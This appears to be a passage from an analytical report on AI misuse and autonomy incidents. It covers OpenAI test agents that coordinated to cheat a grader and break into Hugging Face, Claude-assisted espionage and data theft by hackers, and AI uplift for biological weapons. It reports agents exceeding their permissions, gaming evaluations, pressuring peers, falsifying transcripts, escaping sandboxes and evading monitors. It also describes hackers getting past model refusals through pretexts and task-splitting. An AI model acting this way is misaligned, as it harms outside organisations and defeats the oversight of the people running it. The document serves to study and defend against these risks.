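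Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a grader would examine their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, without the days of work or the attack.

### Coordinators and volunteers

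The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. Wijk and colleagues call the new agent PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE[big] gave other agents hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it.

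Other coordinators took over from PHASEONE[big] for the attack on Hugging Face, and agents specialised in different parts of the work. They developed rules for shared resources, including named owners, holds and vetoes, but the rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, then went ahead when none answered. Agents also overwrote each other's work, and after one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

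Some agents gave up their own chance of passing. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it cannot see what the grader does next. Agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tasks but might tell the others something about the grader. Recruiters pressured reluctant volunteers. One told an agent that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save "hundreds". But the agent that first proposed one type of experiment abandoned its own attempt at it minutes before submitting, because the risk to its task seemed too high.

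The agents at OpenAI were good at contributing to a common effort, unlike the groups that overfished in Piatti and colleagues' experiments, and this made them more dangerous. Their behaviour is closest to what Hammond and colleagues call collusion, although OpenAI wanted the agents to work separately, not to compete.

### More than one agent could do

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. This is a judgement, since nobody ran the same test with and without a message board. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them, and the agents never found a general way to fool the grader during the period studied. The evidence for the benefit of working as a group is strongest in the experiments on the grader, because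 another agent had to be running to receive the result.

A toy calculation shows why sharing discoveries can matter so much. Suppose an attack needs three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of making each one.

- A single agent makes all three with a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million.
- Among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one makes all three is about 0.12 per cent.
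- If the 1,200 share what they find, each discovery only has to occur once, and the chance of getting all three is (1 − 0.99¹²⁰⁰)³, or more than 99.99 per cent.

The probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes the agents fail independently. Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so the real advantage of sharing may be smaller.

### Why nearly all of them joined

The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier test runs that would reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it found a weakness in the company's systems, and hundreds of agents stopped working on other projects to join the attack.

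Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly took part, though some may have done so only briefly. This rate applies only to agents already using an unauthorised message board. Even if OpenAI ran only 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers would be 3.5 per cent of them. We cannot conclude that the others would have refused, because most may never have found the board.

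Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
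| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check this sorting carefully. They emphasise the agents' inclination to help their peers, but only about a fifth of this sample mentioned it. Most sought something that might improve their own score as well as everyone else's.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it took this as permission. The example of other agents helped these agents overcome their doubts, whereas in *Agents of Chaos* Doug's warning made Mira more cautious.

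A few agents refused to take part. Others kept some scruples while hacking. When one asked whether it could email a researcher for access to data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security). A scan of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

These findings contradict a July report in Fortune (2026) that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The agents may not have wanted to damage Hugging Face, but many knew that they had no permission to be in its systems.

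### How the attack ended

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Other activity continued inside OpenAI, where agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July.

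OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, later said that the attackers had stolen no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. He also said that the safety restrictions on closed models, which are meant to prevent misuse, had stopped the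 company from using them to analyse the attack, so it had to switch to an open-weight model.

### Whose intent?

Critch and Russell's decision tree starts from harm to an entire society, so this incident is strictly too small for it. If we apply the tree anyway, hundreds of agents took part, but one company was primarily accountable for them, which rules out Type 1 (diffusion of responsibility) at the first question.

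OpenAI was testing a research prototype in what it thought was a closed environment. If it expected no major effect on society, the incident belongs to Type 2, "bigger than expected". But it was testing for dangerous abilities with safeguards switched off, so someone could argue that it foresaw a serious risk. If it knowingly accepted that risk, the incident would be closer to Type 4, "willful indifference".

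OpenAI staff had also seen signs of this behaviour before the attack, so "unanticipated interaction" overstates how surprising it was. During training on 12 May, an agent left a note asking others to upload a missing file, and by late May an internal team had seen an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, erasing the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage did not realise that agents had been communicating in this way.

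Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. This looks more like poor communication than a decision to let the harm happen, but OpenAI itself supplied the account of who knew what.

A bigger problem is that the tree sorts cases only by people's expectations and intentions. No person intended the attack, so it counts as interaction risk, like the Flash Crash. But OpenAI's agents broke their instructions and were trying to get into Hugging Face, whereas the trading programs in the Flash Crash followed their rules and none was trying to crash the market.

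Deliberate misuse doesn't fit the attack well either, because nobody used the agents to cause harm, whereas hackers direct AI agents at a target. The agents broke in to get a passing score. The break-in was still deliberate, just as it would be for a student who burgles a school to steal exam answers without wanting to hurt anyone.

Applying the law is similarly difficult. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking a website is a crime only if the person does so knowingly. The agents' reasoning would be strong evidence of knowledge if a person had written it. But an AI agent cannot be a defendant, and nothing in either investigation suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening.

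The agents' written reasoning may not reveal everything that caused their behaviour, and some of the causes lay in training. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the research model had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during that run. The attack therefore combined misalignment in individual agents with interaction among them. Many agents had a reason to cheat because their tasks were impossible, and they got help and encouragement through the message board.

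### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. The company had first agreed to two days, then invited them back twice and gave them more data. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

OpenAI set the period the investigators could study, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read began on 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, the company's safeguards and its own investigation. Fortune (2026) drew attention to this narrow scope in August. The investigators also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

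OpenAI had the right to redact anything that was not public. The investigators say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. They also admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot check what they agreed to leave out.

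The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. This model had also powered about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. It made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for one chart, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although the known cases were small tests.

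These problems matter more for claims about why agents acted than for the message count, because those claims depend much more on the model's reading of the transcripts. The count comes from a stored copy of the board, and the investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them.

In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including details of the hack that others in the industry could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. After OpenAI published its report, experts at the security advisory firm IANS said in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) that it still left open what standards and controls the industry should adopt.

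### How serious a warning was it?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects other models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.) Hutchins was more suspicious of OpenAI's motives and called its first disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

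Some of the evidence makes the incident less alarming. The damage was limited, and the agents worked under conditions that OpenAI's customers do not have. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation after learning what to look for, so this result is weaker evidence that the system would catch a different kind of attack.

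The safeguards in ChatGPT also provide little reassurance if a company tests its most capable models without them. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until about a week later, and nobody knows why most of the agents stopped. Even if Hutchins is right about the publicity, the episode is strong evidence that agents can form a large, harmful group without anyone planning it. It is much weaker evidence about how likely such a group is to form elsewhere, or whether one could do catastrophic damage.

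### Pauses and repairs

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July and restricted access to its parameters. On 18 August it announced a wider slowdown, in which it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for its latest models intended for release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. The attack was only part of the reason for the slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities.

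OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly. It also required monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

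Despite these changes, an agent escaped its test environment during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. California later alleged that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours before staff intervened. If that is true and the alert was in the most severe category, OpenAI far exceeded its own 30-minute limit.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its defences, and the agents found new ways to escape and to communicate with one another. OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

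The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that an earlier review had found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified this.

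On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate testing and safeguards had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. As IBTimes UK points out, this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Because the case concerns OpenAI's precautions, the court may not need to decide what the agents intended. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only $400,000, so the state's request for a court order to change OpenAI's practices could matter more than the fine.

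## Hackers who direct AI agents: the 2025 espionage campaign and after

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any person telling them to, but ten months earlier people had deliberately used AI agents to attack other organisations' computers. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that the company made this attribution with "high confidence".

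The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave approval before Claude moved from exploring a network to attacking it, used stolen login details to go further, or took data out. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes.

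If the low figures in these examples are paired with each other, and the high figures with each other, people contributed only about 3 to 5 per cent of the working time, yet they made every decision about whom to attack. Anthropic based its estimate of 80 to 90 per cent on the pace and volume of requests, and does not explain how it weighed an hour of scanning against a minute of judgement. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how much labour the hackers saved than of a lack of control.

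Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks, so the hackers claimed to be employees of security firms testing their clients' defences, and they split the attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The sustained activity eventually led to their detection.

Claude exaggerated its findings, claimed to have login details that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The hackers had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

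Independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account because the company published no technical traces of the attack, such as the addresses of the hackers' servers, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). Such traces would have let outside experts check more of the account and let other companies search their own networks for the same intruders. It is also unclear how much the AI added to what the group could do. GTG-1002 was well resourced and relied mostly on freely available tools, so it could probably have carried out some of these break-ins with more staff instead of AI.

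### The Mexican government records

The next large case left better evidence. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a hacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found records of the attack online, including the hacker's long conversations with Claude. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the attack to a small group, but SC Media and Check Point Research both describe one person.

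The stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records, 15.5 million vehicle records and the details of 3.6 million property owners. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the first figure cannot be a count of living residents.

The hacker wrote more than 1,000 prompts, which led to over 5,000 commands. Claude generated and ran about 75 per cent of the remote activity. GPT-4.1 helped turn data from 305 servers into 2,597 reports, which the hacker gave back to Claude.

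The hacker claimed to be looking for security flaws for a reward, and Claude at first objected that an honest tester has no need to hide what they are doing. The hacker overcame Claude's refusals in about 40 minutes, according to Live Science, though Claude continued to reject some requests. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), OpenAI said its models had refused to help. That is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports, unless OpenAI meant only the openly malicious requests.

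Some of the supposed victims disputed Gambit's account. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco said only federal networks were affected. Gambit also stood to gain from publicity, since it announced $61 million in funding on the day it published its research. But Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, examined more than 350 files from the attack on one victim, a water utility, and confirmed in *AI in the Breach* that the utility's office network had been seriously compromised.

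### Fifty organisations and a swarm of agents

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including some of biological misuse. One hacking group, GTG-10007, targeted about 50 organisations in fields such as education, energy, health care and government. Its members, two of whom were undergraduates, spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha.

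The group ran what Anthropic calls "agent swarms", in which a lead agent divided a job among many others working at the same time. It saved target lists and results so that agents could resume an operation later. Some agents kept working while their owners were away. Thirteen of them collected public material, including notices of US military contracts, on a schedule.

The group took students' personal data from an education company, gained access to a retailer's live systems, and copied citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. One of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in network equipment in a single month. People mostly built the system and used its results. When they took part in break-ins, they concentrated on victims inside China.

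Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. CyberScoop summarised the finding as the end of state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. The two students are weak evidence for this, because they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

A French-speaking activist is a better example. Working alone, this person targeted 42 organisations, most of them connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. However, Anthropic doesn't say what training the activist had. It also chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones, so they don't show how often ordinary criminals succeed with AI. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

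### Catching hackers through their accounts

Anyone who uses Claude or GPT over the internet sends requests through the developer's servers, where the developer can look for signs of misuse. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic used automated checks and human investigations to find and ban 832 accounts that broke its rules on hacking. It keeps queries to its Claude Fable model for 30 days to check them for misuse, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*.

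Safety classifiers can act sooner. If one flags a request to Fable as a security risk, a less capable model answers instead. This is milder than a ban, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why a developer might prefer it. Suppose 100 of every million sessions belong to hackers, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of innocent sessions:

- hackers flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
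- innocent users flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Fewer than one flag in a hundred would then point to a hacker. A company that banned everyone flagged would lose thousands of honest customers, including security staff who ask the same questions as attackers. Investigators can instead look for a pattern across many requests, but this takes time. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the GTG-1002 campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

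Companies also need to warn one another, because a hacker banned from one service can move to another. The hacker in the Mexican case used two companies' models from the start of the data processing. After discovering GTG-1002, Anthropic notified affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners. But Gambit, rather than an AI company, exposed the Mexican theft. It found the evidence in late February 2026, after the attack had ended, and Anthropic then investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts.

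Bans are less useful against hackers who use stolen accounts. The French-speaking activist worked for a month with stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model at the owner's expense. The activity therefore appeared to come from legitimate customers, and cancelling a stolen key would stop the hacker only until they found another.

None of this works if hackers run a model outside its developer's control. ARTEX, an open-source program for testing security, lets users choose which model directs its agents. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, partly because they were cheap and had no observable safeguards against such work. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that ARTEX's developer withdrew the program on 8 October 2026, but copies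 kept spreading. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 installations exposed to the internet.

Restrictions on the best closed models may still deny attackers better help with planning. Frenos, a cybersecurity company, asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. The three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of attempts, compared with 36.2 per cent for the best foreign open-weight model, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The test measured planning from information Frenos supplied, so a high score does not mean a model could carry out the attack.

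### Trusted access and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI chose trusted access for GPT-6 Astra, which it classified on 1 September 2026 as its first model with "critical" hacking ability. It said only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

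Giving more companies early access to a model helps more defenders, but it also gives criminals more accounts to steal. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model. Every route failed, but the attempt shows that companies with early access need strong security.

Checking the user also does not ensure that the agent will stay within its instructions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested an early version of Astra on simulated networks with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same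 in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

These figures measure how often an agent went beyond its task and completed the attack, not how often a hacker would succeed against a real company. Astra's higher rate could therefore reflect greater skill, less restraint or both. Either way, the result suggests a weakness in trusted access, because an honest, carefully vetted tester could still unintentionally start an attack on somebody else.

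### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Anthropic's main argument for releasing models that can hack is that defenders need the same abilities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the data on GTG-1002. Google likewise promotes AI that finds and fixes flaws before attackers can use them. Both companies have a financial interest in this view because they sell AI, but there are good reasons to take it seriously.

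Attackers still depend on old weaknesses. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found that AI tools increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing hackers' methods or the flaws they exploit, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Familiar measures still help, such as repairing known flaws promptly, requiring stronger proof of identity at login and dividing networks so that an intruder cannot reach everything. Google found that current tools also "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic and code, as ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reported.

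Attackers benefit more from speed, though. When a company publishes a fix for its software, it also gives hackers a clue to the flaw. Google described at least one case in which AI turned a new fix into a working attack without human involvement. Customers who take a few days to install the fix are exposed in the meantime. AI can also make detection less of a setback for attackers. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents automatically rewrote its malicious software whenever security products recognised it.

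Lower costs matter even if the success rate stays the same. Suppose an attack succeeds one time in ten. If each attempt costs $10,000, a hacker breaks even only if a success is worth $100,000. If agents cut the cost to $500, a success need only be worth $5,000. These numbers are invented, but by cutting costs, AI can make it worthwhile to attack small organisations that hackers would previously have ignored. Many of these organisations have no security team to run defensive AI.

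In late 2026, companies that help victims of hacking reported 30 to 100 per cent more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). Some of those breaches may not have involved AI, and these companies rarely see attacks that defenders stopped.

Even so, attackers seem to be ahead for now, especially against organisations that are slow to fix known weaknesses. That advantage could shrink if those organisations improve their basic security, or grow if attack tools become harder to detect, as Google's researchers expect them to.

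### From theft to catastrophe

Most of these attacks were for spying or stealing. A catastrophic attack would probably have to disable critical infrastructure, such as electricity or drinking water, in many places at once for long enough that people could not cope.

After the Mexican hacker entered the office network of the water utility serving Monterrey, Claude found a server connected to the industrial control systems. The hacker had shown no earlier interest in such equipment, but Claude identified the server as important and tried to log in. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the hacker reached the control systems. At that point, Dragos had not seen AI agents disrupt infrastructure in any real attack.

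Hackers have since entered other infrastructure operators' computers. In November 2026, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents. Three targeted critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). CISA also reported "numerous" incidents across US government bodies and infrastructure organisations, but gave no number. Breaching an operator's computers does not necessarily give the hacker control of its pumps or power lines.

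Hackers have also attacked many targets at once. The Vanguard USA cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that a Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. In another ARTEX case, hackers compromised customers of a cloud backup service and gained access to the systems of more than 2,250 downstream organisations. A shared supplier can therefore spread the effects of a deliberate attack much as it spreads those of an accidental failure.

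Hackers using AI have breached infrastructure operators and have breached many organisations at once, but none of these cases involved a widespread loss of essential services. Part of the reason may be technical. In the Frenos tests, models sometimes left out critical steps or relied on access they didn't have. Utilities also use different equipment, so a method that shuts down one may not work on the next.

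Motive may matter just as much. Spies usually want to remain unnoticed, and thieves gain little from a blackout. A government at war might want to cause one, so we can infer little about what a determined state could do from the absence of such an attack so far.

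## Biological weapons: how much AI helps and what stands in the way

Making a biological weapon requires laboratory work with living material, whereas a hacker can carry out an entire attack from a keyboard. Much of the dispute about AI and biological weapons is over how much a model can help with that physical work. A biological attack could also do more harm than most hacking, because a disease can keep spreading after the attacker has stopped.

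### Able and willing

*Dark Speculation* (2025) sets out the basic worry, which it takes from the writer Holden Karnofsky. Hardly anyone both knows how to make a biological weapon and wants to use one. If AI can teach would-be attackers what the experts know, many more people could cause mass death.

Much of the relevant science is already public, so it matters whether a model adds anything to a web search. Anthropic has argued that it could, because the internet is full of contradictory information and a website cannot help someone whose experiment has failed. A good enough AI assistant could point to reliable sources and supply tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts rarely write down.

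*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) breaks the danger from catastrophic terrorism into three quantities:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

AI could increase total expected harm without making any weapon deadlier. If twice as many people tried and each was 1.4 times as likely to succeed, expected harm would be 2.8 times as high. The paper predicts that AI-assisted planning will increase both attempts and success rates, but that harm per attack will stay limited because major barriers to carrying out an attack remain.

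Sceptics doubt that terrorists would choose biological weapons at all. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. Their known use of AI fits this preference. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, a researcher who interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, found that they had used leading AI models to make their existing bombs more lethal and to study failed attacks.

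Both sides of the argument can cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin, a chemical weapon, on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*. Aum had also tried to make biological weapons, but those efforts are not known to have killed anyone, even though the cult had money, laboratories and trained scientists.

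*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a group like Aum could do far more damage with AI. Whether that is right depends on why Aum failed. A model might have supplied information the cult lacked, but it would have helped much less if the cult lacked practical skill or the organisation to run a long and careful project in secret. The case is good evidence that willingness and money are not enough, but it doesn't show which of the other obstacles AI would remove.

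### A trial with 153 novices

The best direct evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in for a dangerous virus.

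The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants received no instructions for the experiments and had to work out which materials they needed. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could contribute without that protection.

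The main test was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

AI users did better on some intermediate measures. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

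The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, and forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The tasks were much harder than either group expected. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is strong evidence against a very large effect from these models, but it does little to rule out a smaller one.

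Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. The models often gave wrong answers in the task that involved analysing genetic sequences, and novices would have had trouble spotting the errors. Participants who used AI more heavily did not do better at growing cells, and between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping.

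The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could make its result overstate or understate the risk. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain without attracting attention, and nobody had to combine the steps into one project. But the models date from mid-2025. GPT-5 arrived two weeks before the trial ended, and AI companies have released much stronger models since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

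### Newer models, and scientists who already have laboratories

No comparable trial of 2026 models has settled how much more they help. Developers instead test models against thresholds, levels of ability at which they apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic found that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says it cannot give the same assurance for its current models, which does not mean it has found that they have passed the threshold. As a precaution, Anthropic restricted how Claude Fable 5 responds to a wide range of biological requests, and Fable now routes most biology and chemistry questions to an older model, Opus 4.8.

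The uncertainty will be hard to remove. Steph Guerra of the think tank Rand told The Irish Times that testers cannot check the whole process, because that would mean letting a person make a real weapon. Testers can let a model attack a simulated computer network, but an equivalent biological test needs slow, expensive laboratory work, some of which would be too dangerous to attempt. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said scientists had not reached a consensus on the level of risk.

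Anthropic's September 2026 report adds five cases of people using Claude for research that could have both medical and military uses. All of these people were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

- A platform in a region that Anthropic does not serve gave virologists hidden access to Claude. Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make a virus spread more easily. The work was to take place at a military institute.
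- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Classifiers on the stronger models confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest ones, and Anthropic judged that most of the help was clerical.
- A customer of another reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application about a family of viruses in roughly an hour. The classifier let it through, because the stated aim was to make a virus less harmful.
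- Two researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to study or redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes. The classifier mostly allowed this too.

These cases are of little use for judging whether AI can turn a novice into a bioweapon maker, because the people involved already had training and several had laboratories. They do show that skilled researchers at state institutions want to use American models enough to disguise where they are. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

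David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, was encouraged that Anthropic had detected and disrupted the misuse, as he wrote in NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*. That is reasonable, but the operator of the virologists' platform regained access within days of the ban. A company can also report only the cases it finds, and outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's judgements because it withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

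### What developers can do

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review by Isabella Duan and colleagues, identifies five practices that developers now use. Developers change the model itself by filtering its training data and training it further to behave safely. Monitoring and access control apply once people can use the model. Testing before release does not directly block misuse, but it helps a developer decide how strict the other safeguards should be.

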